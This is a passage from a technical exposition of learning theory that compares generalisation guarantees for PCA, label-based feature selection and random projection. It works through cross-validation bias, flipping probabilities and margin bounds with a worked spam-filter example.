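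Another remedy is to fit PCA to the training and test inputs together. Swapping a training email with a test email then leaves the map unchanged, so the coin-tossing argument works with the real test set in place of the ghost sample. With 100,000 emails in each set, 100 dimensions and no training errors, the error on the test batch is at most 1.3% with 95% probability. This is half the usual limit, because the proof no longer needs the step from the ghost sample to the true error. However, the guarantee covers only the emails in that batch.

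Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that using such a batch to estimate the error on later data can bias the estimate. In their main example, they keep the features with the highest variance across the training and validation inputs combined, then run linear regression on those features. They averaged a million simulated runs for each setting, with 100 or 1,000 features and 15 to 150 training examples, and found that the bias can be large. The validation error can be too low or too high, depending on the data, the learner and the sample sizes.

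The mistake is common. A standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, describes label-free screening before cross-validation as safe. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers with cross-validated predictions in a year and a half of *Science*, and seven of those studies had preprocessed the entire data set first, one with PCA. Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015) had already found, in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, that fitting PCA before cross-validation made the error estimates too optimistic on gene-expression data. The easy fix is to fit the map on the training part alone, train the classifier on the mapped examples, and apply the same map to the validation part.

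### Why the norm-based bound survives

The margin bound from Rademacher complexity holds without these precautions. Suppose the k directions are orthogonal and have length 1, as PCA's do, and the classifier's weight vector w also has length 1. The equivalent weight vector on the original features, Aᵀw, then has length 1 too. The Rademacher bound holds for all weight vectors of length 1 at once, so it covers this one however the learner chose the directions, even if it used the labels. The limit is therefore still the earlier 6.7% for 100,000 emails and R/γ = 10, plus the share of training emails whose margin after projection is γ or less.

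This safety comes at a price, since k has disappeared from the formula. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction*, tried to put it back. For data vectors of length at most 1, they measure how close the sample lies to a k-dimensional subspace by η, the average squared distance to it. They prove that the Rademacher complexity of the unit-length linear scores is at most

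17·√(k/n) + √(η/n).

The resulting guarantee holds for every subspace at once, so the learner may choose one by running PCA on the training inputs. But the ordinary norm-based bound on the same complexity is 1/√n, which is smaller for every k. With 100,000 emails and a single dimension, the term in k alone adds 0.108 to the guarantee, while the whole ordinary bound adds 0.006. The theorem shows that PCA does little harm when η is small, because training on the projected points changes the average hinge loss (the support vector machine's loss) by at most √η. It cannot show that PCA helps, and Gottlieb and colleagues say in a footnote that their bounds do not explain the improvements some experimenters have reported.

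### When the labels choose the map

If the learner may pick any linear map after seeing the labels, the effective class is the union of the classes for all maps. Even for k = 1, this union contains every linear classifier on the original features, because any weight vector can serve as the single row of A. Its VC dimension is d + 1, the same as without the reduction. Every linear classifier already reduces an email to one number, the weighted sum of its features, and compares that number with a cutoff. If we treated a map chosen using the labels as fixed, we would wrongly conclude that the class of all linear classifiers has VC dimension 2.

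Choosing k of the d original features is much more restrictive. Each of the C(d, k) possible selections gives a class of linear classifiers with VC dimension k + 1, so the union bound adds ln C(d, k) to the capacity term. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 features out of 10,000, which adds about 77. The table gives the limit on true error for a filter with no training errors on 100,000 emails, with δ = 0.05.

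| Features used, out of 10,000 | Chosen in advance | Chosen with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35% | 0.58% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 28% |

The same bound for all 10,000 features is vacuous, so feature selection can improve a guarantee considerably, even after a correction for the search. The correction covers every selection method, from a quick ranking of single words to a search through all subsets. It grows roughly as k·ln(d/k), so a tenfold increase in irrelevant features increases it only moderately. However, a useful guarantee requires a large sample. With 1,000 emails instead of 100,000, the limits for 10 features are 21% and 43%.

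Studies of gene expression often have far fewer examples than that. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two well-known cancer data sets, one with 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes, and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. Earlier studies had reported almost perfect classification from two or three genes. But they had selected the genes using all the samples before estimating the error, so the test samples had already influenced the choice of genes.

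Ambroise and McLachlan compared this with proper ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the samples into ten parts, selects genes and trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing once. For a linear classifier that added genes one at a time, the uncorrected error on the colon data was 6.5% with three genes, while the corrected error was about 15% with more than seven. On the leukaemia data, the uncorrected error with three genes was zero and the corrected error was about 5%.

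They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples so that no gene carried real information about them. A support vector machine that repeatedly discarded the genes with the least weight still had zero training error. Its uncorrected cross-validation error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight, while the corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%. Consistent with this, choosing 8 of 2,000 genes adds about 50 to the capacity term, which is far too much for 62 samples and makes the bound vacuous.

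*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* later noted that a fairly large number of publications still contained the bias, although it was well known by then.

### Guarantees for reductions that the learner fits

Despite this risk, there is a good reason to let the labels influence the map. Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Storcheus (2015), in *Foundations of Coupled Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, give an example of four points in the plane where the two classes differ only in the direction of lower variance. PCA to one dimension keeps the other direction and maps points of opposite classes to the same place, so every classifier on the reduced data has an error of at least 1/2.

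In their own method, labels influence the map only slightly. The learner uses them to weight p kernels. PCA on a separate, larger unlabelled sample then determines the projection to r dimensions, and a linear classifier with a weight vector of length at most 1 is applied to the projected data. Because the labels adjust only p numbers, they cannot pick an arbitrary subspace.

Their bound on the Rademacher complexity of this whole procedure depends on Λ, an upper limit on the sum of the r largest eigenvalues that PCA finds. For uncentred data, this sum is the average squared length of the projected vectors, so Λ plays the same role as R² in the margin bound. Apart from logarithms and constants, the complexity is of order √(Λ/n), and Mohri and colleagues prove that it is at least √(Λ/(2n)) for some data and kernels. A projection that discards a lot of length therefore seems to improve the guarantee.

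Reducing Λ barely lowers the upper bound. The bound contains Λ plus a number that is always above 4, and Λ is at most 1 because the kernels are normalised. With ten kernels, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, reducing Λ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the main term only from 0.059 to 0.057. For comparison, the complexity of a single normalised kernel without projection is at most 0.003.

A further term is inversely proportional to the eigengap, the difference between the r-th and the (r + 1)-th eigenvalue. Mohri and colleagues show why some such dependence is unavoidable. If the variances along two axes are 1 + ε and 1, PCA to one dimension picks the axis with the larger variance. Changing each variance by ε can swap them and turn the projection by 90 degrees, however small ε is. A projection estimated from a sample may therefore have little in common with the one for the true distribution.

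Other guarantees let the labels shape the map more directly. *A Dimension-Independent Generalization Bound for Kernel Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2015) gives the first sample-size guarantee for a variant of PCA that uses the labels to extract features, and the guarantee does not depend on the original dimension. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) covers an encoder, meaning any trained map from inputs to a shorter representation, with a classifier on top. Its limit on the gap depends on the encoder alone and not on the classifier. By contrast, anyone who quotes k + 1 for a learned map counts only the capacity of the final classifier and ignores the encoder.

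A designer who only wants to choose k doesn't need capacity bounds. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, look for the smallest number of dimensions that predicts as well as a generous maximum. They divide the data into folds and, for each fold, fit the map on the other folds. On those same folds they train one predictor on the first k coordinates and another on all the coordinates, then compare the two on the held-out fold. Starting from k = 0, they add dimensions until the difference in performance is no longer statistically significant.

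If k dimensions are enough and both predictors are compared on exactly the same held-out examples, the random errors in the two estimates cancel almost completely and the usual test fails. Yu and colleagues therefore use partly different examples for the two predictors, with an overlap of 80% in their simulations. The procedure keeps the probability of choosing too many dimensions below a preset level, at least for large samples, and also limits the probability of choosing too few. It does not limit the true error of the final classifier. A guarantee on that error still requires fresh labelled data or a bound that accounts for how the learner chose the map.

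## Random projection and what happens to the margin

A projection matrix drawn at random, independently of the training set, automatically satisfies the first two premises of the argument for projection. The third premise, that the training error stays low, depends on the margin. Random projection distorts the positions of the emails, but this does little harm if a separating hyperplane passes far from all of them.

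### From lengths to inner products

Let A be a matrix with k rows and d columns whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k. Each of the k numbers in Ax is a random weighted sum of the features of x, with mean 0 and variance ‖x‖²/k. The squared length of Ax is the sum of their squares, so it equals ‖x‖² on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/k) times ‖x‖². For k = 200, the standard deviation is 10% of ‖x‖², however many features x has.

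The **Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma**, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984, extends this to many points at once. For any m points in any number of dimensions, some linear map to order ln(m)/ε² dimensions changes every squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In the form that Blum uses, a random A breaks these limits for any one pair of points with probability at most

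2·exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4).

A union bound over the pairs then gives the lemma. 100,000 emails form about five billion pairs, and keeping all their squared distances within 10% of the original values with 95% confidence takes about 11,600 dimensions. A given linear classifier depends on far fewer quantities, the inner products of its weight vector with each email.

Preserving lengths also preserves inner products, because any two vectors satisfy

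‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖² = 4(u·v).

Suppose u and v have length 1, and A changes the squared lengths of u + v and u − v by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Since A(u + v) = Au + Av, the identity also holds for Au and Av. Kakade, in *Dimensionality Reduction and Learning*, uses it to obtain

4(Au·Av) ≥ (1 − ε)‖u + v‖² − (1 + ε)‖u − v‖² = 4(u·v) − 4ε.

The same steps give an upper limit, so the inner product changes by at most ε. Two lengths must be preserved, so the probability of failure is at most 4·exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4). The limit on the change in each length is a percentage of that length, but the limit on the change in the inner product is ε regardless of the inner product's size. A shift of 0.05 makes little difference to an inner product of 0.8 but can change the sign of one of 0.02.

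### How many dimensions keep the emails separable

Suppose every email is scaled to length 1, so that R = 1 and the margin as a distance equals the margin as a cosine. Suppose also that a weight vector w of length 1 separates n training emails with margin γ, so y(w·x) ≥ γ for each. If A changes each inner product w·x by at most ε = γ/2, then y(Aw·Ax) is still at least γ/2, and Aw separates the projected emails. Because this separator exists, ERM on the projected emails will reach zero training error, even if w is unknown.

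The union bound over n emails limits the probability of failure to 4n·exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4). Setting this to δ gives

k ≥ 4·ln(4n/δ)/(ε² − ε³), with ε = γ/2.

With d = 10,000 features, n = 100,000 emails and δ = 0.05, about 1,360 dimensions are enough for γ = 0.5. For γ = 0.1, the formula gives about 26,800, which is more than the original 10,000. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so if the data had a million features, the same 26,800 dimensions would be a large reduction. The number of emails has little effect, as ten times as many would add about 200 dimensions for γ = 0.5.

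The cosine margin after projection can be slightly less than γ/2, because Aw and the projected emails may be longer than 1. For γ = 0.5, their squared lengths can grow by up to 25%, which leaves a cosine of at least 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Also keeping the lengths within this limit requires k to be about 3% larger.

If the emails only have to stay separable, with no particular margin, ε can be just under γ instead of γ/2. The requirement then falls to about 510 dimensions for γ = 0.5 and 7,070 for γ = 0.1.

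Some dependence on 1/γ² is unavoidable. For γ = 0.1, linear classifiers can label 100 emails whose vectors are at right angles to each other in every possible way with margin 0.1. After projection to fewer than 49 dimensions, linear classifiers can produce fewer than half of these labellings, by Cover's count.

### Why the margin has to be an angle

If the emails do not have a common length, a large margin does not guarantee that the classes stay separable after projection. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with four points in the plane. The positive points are (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the negative points are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The horizontal axis separates the two classes with a distance margin of 1. A projection onto a random line through the origin keeps them separable if the line is within 45 degrees of the vertical, which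 has probability 1/2.

If we move the points outwards to horizontal positions −100 and 100, the distance margin is still 1, but the line has to be within about 0.6 degrees of the vertical, and the probability falls to 0.6%. We can make the probability as small as we like by moving the points out further. The cosine margin does reflect this growing difficulty, falling from 0.71 to 0.01.

For data of varying length, the relevant margin is therefore the cosine. Shi and colleagues prove that a cosine margin of γ shrinks by at most 2ε/(1 − ε) if

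k > 12·ln(6n/δ)/(3ε² − 2ε³).

In the email example, guaranteeing any positive margin this way takes about 1,900 dimensions for γ = 0.5 and 29,700 for γ = 0.1. The result also extends to more than two classes, where the number of dimensions required increases only logarithmically with the number of classes.

The cosine also explains why random projection did so badly on Turgeman and Tirer's two Gaussian clouds. The clouds' centres were four standard deviations apart, but with 10,000 noisy features, a typical point is about 100 standard deviations from the midpoint between the centres. So the cosine of the point's angle with the best weight vector is only about 0.02.

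### The probability that a label flips

A classifier's label depends only on the sign of w·x, so a random projection doesn't need to keep w·x within ε of its original value. In *Sharp Generalization Error Bounds for Randomly-projected Classifiers* (2013), Durrant and Kabán therefore calculated the probability that the projection changes the sign, which they call the **flipping probability**. For a projection matrix with normally distributed entries, this probability depends only on k and the angle between w and x.

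To bound it, let θ be the angle between w and yx for a correctly classified email of length 1. We can write yx as cos θ·w + sin θ·v, where v has length 1 and is at right angles to w. Then

Aw·A(yx) = cos θ·‖Aw‖² + sin θ·(Aw·Av).

The vectors Aw and Av are independent. Once Aw is fixed, Aw·Av is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖Aw‖/√k. The label flips only if this random term outweighs the positive first term, which has probability at most exp(−k‖Aw‖²·cot²θ/2). Averaging over the random length of Aw turns this into (sin θ)ᵏ, which is at most

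exp(−k·cos²θ/2).

*Structure from Randomness in Halfspace Learning with the Zero-One Loss* (Kabán and Durrant, 2020) gives the same exponential bound and an exact formula for the flipping probability. The exact probability is θ/π with one dimension and (1 − cos θ)/2 with two. When cos θ = 0.1 and k = 100, it is about 16%, while the exponential bound is 61%. If the entries of A are random plus and minus signs, which take less computation, the bound is exp(−k·cos²θ/8), so the same guarantee requires four times as many dimensions.

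All n training emails keep their correct labels with probability at least 1 − δ if n·exp(−kγ²/2) ≤ δ, or

k ≥ 2·ln(n/δ)/γ².

That is 117 dimensions for γ = 0.5 and 2,902 for γ = 0.1. The earlier figure of 26,800 was higher because of the particular proof used and because it required the projection to preserve half the margin. Even at γ = 0.1, a random projection from 10,000 features to about 3,000 almost certainly leaves the emails separable, though perhaps with hardly any margin.

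Projecting onto a single random line still preserves a little information. Blum considers a random weight vector h at an angle of at most π/2 from w. An email with cosine margin γ is at an angle of at most π/2 − γ from w, so h misclassifies it with probability at most 1/2 − γ/π. A random linear classifier therefore has an error of at most 1/2 − γ/4 with probability of order γ. A learner can draw such classifiers until one does slightly better than guessing, which takes about 1/γ tries. It can then use boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one.

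### Separating a distribution instead of a sample

The number of dimensions needed to keep the training emails separable grows with ln n, because a larger training set offers more chances for a flip. If the learner can accept a few errors, n drops out. Let α be the largest acceptable probability of error on a fresh email. Arriaga and Vempala (2006), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, and Balcan, Blum and Vempala (2006), in *Kernels as Features*, work with this kind of guarantee. If w separates the whole distribution with cosine margin γ, then

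k of order (1/γ²)·ln(1/(αδ))

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of A, some linear classifier on the projected emails then has margin at least γ/2 on all but a share α of the distribution.

Each email has a small probability of going wrong over the draw of A, so the expected share of emails that go wrong is equally small. If that expected share is at most αδ, then by Markov's inequality the actual share exceeds α with probability at most δ. If only the labels need to be correct, without a margin, the flipping bound shows that k ≥ 2·ln(1/(αδ))/γ² is enough. With α = 1% and δ = 0.05, this is 61 dimensions for γ = 0.5 and 1,521 for γ = 0.1, however many emails there are.

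Shi and colleagues object that this formula requires infinitely many dimensions when α is zero, so it cannot guarantee separation without errors. The objection holds for a distribution over infinitely many emails, but not for a finite training set. If each of n emails has weight 1/n, an error below 1/n must be zero, so α can be set just below 1/n. The required number of dimensions is then finite and, as before, includes ln(n/δ).

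Classifying a whole distribution without error can require most of the original dimensions. Suppose future emails can be any vectors of length 1 with margin at least γ. A classifier on the projected data corresponds to a weight vector on the original features, and that vector must have a cosine of more than √(1 − γ²) with w to classify every email correctly. The vector lies in a random k-dimensional subspace, where the best available cosine is about √(k/d). Separation without errors therefore takes about (1 − γ²)d dimensions, which is 7,500 of 10,000 for γ = 0.5 and 9,900 for γ = 0.1.

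Fewer dimensions are enough when the emails occupy only a small part of the space. *On Linear Separability under Linear Compression* (McVay, Liu and Narayanan, 2022) proves that a distribution stays perfectly separable under any linear map that changes the inner products between its possible emails by less than γ². The condition does not involve w, so one can check it for PCA as well as for a random matrix. The proof uses a weight vector that is a multiple of the difference between two averages of emails, one from each class, so limiting the change in inner products between emails also limits the change in their inner products with the weight vector. The resulting limit is γ² instead of γ, which is stricter (0.01 instead of 0.1 for γ = 0.1).

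For email vectors of length 1, where each email contains at most s different words, McVay and colleagues show that k of order (s·ln(d/s) + ln(1/δ))/γ⁴ is enough. With s = 100, d = 10,000 and γ = 0.5, their exact formula gives about 15,800 times an unspecified constant, so it guarantees a reduction only for much larger vocabularies.

### Flips against capacity

Real data are rarely separable, and a few emails nearly always lie close to the hyperplane. Kabán and Durrant therefore use the average flipping probability instead of the smallest margin. Let L* be the true error of the best linear classifier on the original features, and let F be the probability that this classifier labels a fresh email correctly and the random projection then flips the label. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, ERM on the projected emails returns a classifier with

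true error ≤ L* + c·√((k + 1 + ln(1/δ))/n) + F/δ,

where c is an unspecified constant. The proof first applies the VC bound to linear classifiers on k features, which limits how far ERM can fall behind the best projected classifier. That classifier is at least as good as the projected version of the best original one, whose additional errors are all flips. Markov's inequality bounds their share by F/δ.

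The published bound also allows F + √(ln(1/δ)/2) in place of F/δ, but the alternative is below 1 only if δ is above about 13.5%, so it doesn't help at the usual confidence levels.

The capacity term grows as √k, while the flips shrink exponentially in k. The table uses the exponential bound for F, with 100,000 emails, δ = 0.05 and, for illustration, c = 1. It assumes that all emails have the same cosine.

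| Dimensions, k | Capacity term | Flips, cosine 0.5 | Flips, cosine 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.021 | 0.135 | above 1 |
| 75 | 0.028 | 0.002 | above 1 |
| 400 | 0.064 | below 0.001 | above 1 |
| 1,600 | 0.127 | below 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 5,000 | 0.224 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The best k is about 75 for a cosine of 0.5 and about 1,600 for a cosine of 0.1. Adding dimensions beyond the best k raises capacity but prevents almost no further flips.

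An email that the original classifier gets right has a flipping probability of at most 1/2, so emails near the hyperplane can raise F only by a limited amount. However, the bound divides F by δ, which magnifies the increase. If 1% of emails lie almost on the hyperplane, F rises by about 0.005 and the bound by 0.1. The bound rises this much because Markov's inequality is loose. A typical random matrix flips only about half of those emails.

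The flipping probability also doesn't account for data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. If all emails lie in a 3-dimensional subspace, a random projection to three or more dimensions maps different emails to different points and preserves every linear classifier. But F depends only on k and the angles, so for small k the bound still includes many flips. The classifier Aw makes those errors, although another classifier on the projected data makes none.

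Kabán and Reeve have since extended the approach to other learning problems. The properties that make these problems solvable in a random subspace include the margin, the intrinsic dimension of the data and how quickly the variance falls from one principal direction to the next.

### One map for every problem

All these guarantees apply when the emails and their labels, or the distribution that produces them, are fixed before A is drawn. For any fixed A with k less than d, some problem is separable before projection but not after it. A maps some vector x of length 1 to zero, so it also maps −x to zero. If x and −x have different labels, the classifier with w = x separates them with the largest possible margin, but every classifier on the projected data must give them the same label.

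The **sign-rank** of a class is the smallest number of dimensions in which a single map, possibly nonlinear, can place all the inputs so that every rule in the class becomes exactly a linear classifier through the origin. The probabilistic version allows a random map and a few errors. For each problem that some rule in the class solves perfectly, the map must, with probability at least 1 − δ, allow a linear classifier with error at most α.

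Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) argue in *Approximate is Good Enough* that the probabilistic version is the right one for learning, since a learner never needs an exact representation of every rule. Applying the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to every pair of a rule and an input gives a single exact map, but its dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs and is infinite for infinite classes. A random map that is allowed a small error avoids this because it requires no union bound.

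They also found a class on strings of m signs for which a random map needs only on the order of m⁴/ε dimensions to achieve an average error of ε, while an exact map needs a number of dimensions exponential in m^(1/4). They asked whether the gap could be infinite.

Chornomaz and colleagues showed that a random map can need fewer dimensions than any fixed continuous map, using linear classifiers with margin 1/3 on vectors of length 1. Their random maps need on the order of ln(1/(αδ)) dimensions, regardless of d. By the flipping bound, 137 dimensions are enough for α = 1% and δ = 0.05. A fixed continuous map needs all d dimensions, even if any error below 1/2 is allowed. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from the unit sphere in d dimensions to fewer than d dimensions sends some pair of opposite points to the same place, just as a linear map does. If each of those two points has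 probability 1/2, every classifier applied after the map has an error of 1/2.

Chornomaz and colleagues prove a weaker result for discontinuous maps. A fixed map with allowed error α needs at least (1 − α)/α dimensions, or d if that is smaller. For α = 1%, that is at least 99 dimensions when d is 99 or more. To prove this, suppose a map into k dimensions has an error below 1/(k + 1). Then for any k + 1 equally likely points, some weight vector labels them all correctly. The weight vectors that label one point correctly form a convex set, and by Helly's theorem, if every k + 1 of finitely many convex sets in k dimensions share a point, all of them do. The map is therefore exact, and an exact map is known to need d dimensions. Chornomaz and colleagues conjecture that even for a fixed α, the number of dimensions grows without limit as d grows. Their class also consists of partial functions,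 which leave points inside the margin unlabelled, whereas Kamath and colleagues had asked about ordinary classes.

One random matrix can still work for many problems if we fix the problems before drawing it. For 1,000 spam filters with different users' labels, we replace δ with δ/1,000, which adds only about 55 dimensions to the flipping bound when γ = 0.5.

### Most classes have no low-dimensional linear form

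A large margin is a strong assumption, and a small VC dimension does not imply it. Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002), in *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces*, considered all classes of N rules on N inputs with VC dimension below 2j, for a fixed j of at least 2. As N grows, all but a vanishing share of them need more than order

N^(1 − 1/j − 1/2ʲ)

dimensions to become linear classifiers. For j = 10, the exponent is about 0.9. Giving every input its own axis takes N dimensions and works for any class, so for most classes hardly any reduction is possible.

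The proof compares the number of classes with small VC dimension to the number that linear classifiers in r dimensions can produce. A class of N rules on N inputs is a table of N² labels. If the class shatters 2j inputs, then 2ʲ of its rules all answer +1 on the same j inputs, so the table contains a 2ʲ × j block of +1s. A table without such a block therefore has VC dimension below 2j. Some of these tables contain about N^(2 − 1/j − 1/2ʲ) entries of +1, and changing any of those entries to −1 cannot create a block, so the number of classes with VC dimension below 2j is at least 2 to that power. Linear classifiers in r dimensions are specified by only 2Nr numbers, r for each rule and r for each input, and Ben-David and colleagues cite a theorem that limits how many tables these numbers can produce. Unless r is nearly as large as N, linear classifiers can produce only a tiny share of the classes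 with VC dimension below 2j.

Random projection can also rule out large margins. If a class had a representation with a large margin in any number of dimensions, a random projection would turn it into one with few dimensions. Most classes have no representation with few dimensions, so their margins can be hardly better than the 1/√N that comes from giving each of the N inputs its own axis.

A large margin allows a random projection to few dimensions, but even a very simple class that can be represented in few dimensions may lack a large margin. Cutoffs on N numbers, for example, have VC dimension 1 and can be represented in two dimensions as linear classifiers through the origin. An adversary can force any learner of this class to make about log₂N mistakes, while the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes when the margin is γ. No representation through the origin can therefore have a margin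 above about 1/√(log₂N), which is about 0.23 for a million numbers. Later work that Ben-David and colleagues cite puts the best possible margin at roughly π/(2·ln N), or 0.11 for a million numbers.

These counts treat all classes alike, and the classes people use may be exceptions, as Ben-David and colleagues themselves point out. For example, rules that require a particular combination of yes-or-no features, such as "contains 'prize' and does not contain 'meeting'", need only one dimension per feature, although m features give 2ᵐ possible inputs.

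The result also concerns maps that must work for every distribution with few or no errors. If the distribution is known and a fixed error ε is acceptable, Kamath and colleagues show that a class of VC dimension v needs at most order v·(K/ε)ᵛ dimensions, for some constant K. They use a theorem by David Haussler showing that a limited number of representative rules can approximate every rule in the class on that distribution. The outputs of these representative rules can serve as the new features. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs N, but it is exponential in v, so it is low only for classes with a very small VC dimension.

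## When a margin-preserving reduction tightens the bound

Random projection keeps large-margin data separable, so ERM on the projected emails can have both a small VC dimension and no training errors. How much this improves the guarantee depends on which bound the learner had before projection. A learner that returns an arbitrary separating hyperplane has only the VC bound for d features, while one that returns a large-margin hyperplane already has a bound that does not contain d.

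### Three guarantees for one problem

Suppose emails are vectors of length 1 with 10,000 features, and some hyperplane through the origin separates all of them with margin γ = 0.2. Linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension 10,000 on these features. Projecting the emails to k dimensions reduces the VC dimension to k. By the flipping bound, projecting to k = 2·ln(n/δ)/γ² dimensions keeps all n training emails separable with probability at least 1 − δ.

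The table compares the VC bound for zero training error on the original features, the same bound after projection, and the Rademacher margin bound on the original features. The margin bound assumes that γ was fixed in advance and that no training email lies inside the margin. Each bound holds with 95% probability. For the projected bound, half of the 5% failure probability covers the random draw of the projection matrix.

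| Emails, n | Projected dimensions, k | VC bound, 10,000 features | VC bound after projection | Margin bound, no projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 761 | 1.15 | 0.144 | 0.036 |
| 1 million | 876 | 0.182 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 10 million | 991 | 0.025 | 0.0031 | 0.0035 |
| 100 million | 1,106 | 0.0031 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 |

Projection tightens the VC bound about eightfold in every row. With 100,000 emails, it lowers the bound from a vacuous value to 14.4%, but a learner that finds the large-margin hyperplane has a bound of 3.6% without projection.

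The projected bound is the smallest in the last two rows because it shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the Rademacher bound shrinks as 1/√n. This advantage disappears against the tight margin bound of Larsen and Schalburg, which is of order (κ/n)·ln(n/κ) when no training email lies inside the margin. Here κ is again R²/γ², or 25. Putting a k of order κ·ln n into the VC bound gives order (κ/n)·ln n·ln(n/κ), which is worse by a factor of ln n. (The tight bound has an unspecified constant, so it gives no figures for the table.)

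Even with a better learner on the projected data, projection can beat the tight margin bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Grønlund and colleagues proved their lower bound of order κ/n for every learning algorithm, including randomised ones, so it also applies to training after a random projection.

The VC bound for 10,000 features may be somewhat loose. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) points out that the general bound is tight for some classes of a given VC dimension, but not necessarily for halfspaces. When training error is zero, the bound is loose by at most a logarithmic factor, because learning any class of VC dimension v takes at least order v/ε examples.

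The projected bound does have a practical advantage in that the learner need not know γ. For any k chosen in advance, the bound holds whenever the training error after projection is zero. The margin only helps predict whether it will be zero.

### The projection inside the margin bound

The projected bound and the margin bound are so close because Grønlund and colleagues prove the margin bound using a random projection. The projection is used only in the proof, and the learner still works with the original features.

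The proof starts with a weight vector w of length 1 and emails x of length at most R. It uses a random projection matrix A with k rows, as before, and then rounds each coordinate of Aw up or down at random to a multiple of 1/√k. The probabilities are set so that the average rounded value equals the original coordinate. The score w̃·Ax, where w̃ is the rounded vector, replaces w·x.

Projection and rounding both disturb the score, but rarely by much. If an email has margin at least γ under w, its rounded margin is γ/2 or less with probability at most

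7·exp(−kγ²/(120R²)).

The same limit applies to the probability that an email w misclassifies gets a rounded margin of 0.49γ or more.

Rounding also makes the number of classifiers finite. The squared length of w̃ is nearly always at most 6. Multiplying w̃ by √k then gives k integers whose squares add up to at most 6k, so their absolute values do too. There are at most 2^(5.5k) such lists of integers. The union bound for a finite class therefore applies with ln M of order k, regardless of the number of original features.

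The learner chooses w after seeing the training set, so the bound must hold for every w at once. For a fixed matrix A, the union bound shows that a training set is very likely to be representative for all the rounded vectors simultaneously. Markov's inequality then shows that a typical training set is representative for nearly all matrices. Which matrices these are does not depend on w, so the proof can average over matrices for any w the learner picks.

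The rest is a chain of three comparisons, with all shares averaged over the matrix and the rounding. Choosing k = 240·(R²/γ²)·ln n makes the probabilities above at most 7/n². When no training email lies inside the margin, we get:

- The true error of w is at most the share of new emails with a rounded margin of 0.49γ or less, plus 1/n.
- That share is at most the share of training emails with a rounded margin of γ/2 or less, plus terms of order (k + ln(1/δ))/n.
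- The share of training emails with such a rounded margin is at most 1/n², apart from constants.

Together they bound the true error by a quantity of order (κ·ln n + ln(1/δ))/n. If a share s of the training emails lies inside the margin, the bound also contains s and a square-root term.

With R/γ = 5 and 100,000 emails, this k is about 69,000, nearly seven times the original number of features. The proof still works when k is larger than d, because it uses the projection to replace infinitely many weight vectors with a finite set whose size does not depend on d. This works even in infinitely many dimensions, but it relies on inner products. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) notes that much of the existing work on margins makes such strong geometric assumptions.

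Larsen and Schalburg obtain their tighter bound by using a smaller k. Projection and rounding then push more emails across the threshold, and the older proof adds all these crossings to the error. But both training emails and new emails cross, so the crossings largely cancel when we compare the two groups. Once every email is extended to length 1, its probability of crossing depends only on its original margin. Larsen and Schalburg can therefore treat this probability as a loss and use Rademacher complexity to bound the difference between the groups. For R = 1, this lets them choose k of order ln(e/s)/γ² instead of ln(n)/γ². With 10% of 100,000 training emails inside the margin, the logarithm falls from 11.5 to 3.3.

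### A learner that ignores the margin

Some of the hyperplanes that ERM can return generalise very badly. Suppose each email has 10,000,001 features, exactly two of which are non-zero. The first feature is +1 in spam and −1 in legitimate email. The other non-zero feature is equally likely to be any of the remaining 10 million, and has the same value as the first.

A filter that uses only the first feature is perfect. Now consider a filter that gives weight 1 to the first feature, 0 to every rare feature that occurs in the training set, and −2 to all other rare features. It labels every training email correctly. But if a new email has a rare feature that was not in the training set, the weights add up to 1 − 2 = −1, and the filter gets the label wrong. With 100,000 training emails, at most 1% of the rare features can occur in the training set, so the true error is at least 99%. In general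 it is at least

1 − n/(d − 1),

although the training error is zero.

After random projection to 61 dimensions, the VC bound limits the true error of every ERM filter to 1.6%, with 95% probability overall. The perfect filter has a cosine margin of 1/√2, so the projected training set stays separable with probability at least 97.5%. The bad filter needs the right weight on each of about 9.9 million unseen features, but a projected filter can only combine 61 random rows. With a billion features, the bad filter's error would be at least 99.99%, while the limit after projection would still be 1.6%.

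In this example, projection lowers both the worst error that ERM can make and the bound on that error. A margin-maximising learner would not need the projection. The hyperplane with the largest margin gives positive weight to the first feature and to the rare features in the training set, and zero weight to the others, so it classifies every email correctly. The perceptron also classifies every email correctly after its first training email. The bad filter has a weight vector of length about 6,300, so its margin is only about 1/6,300. Its R²/γ² is about 79 million, far above n, so the margin bound gives no guarantee for it.

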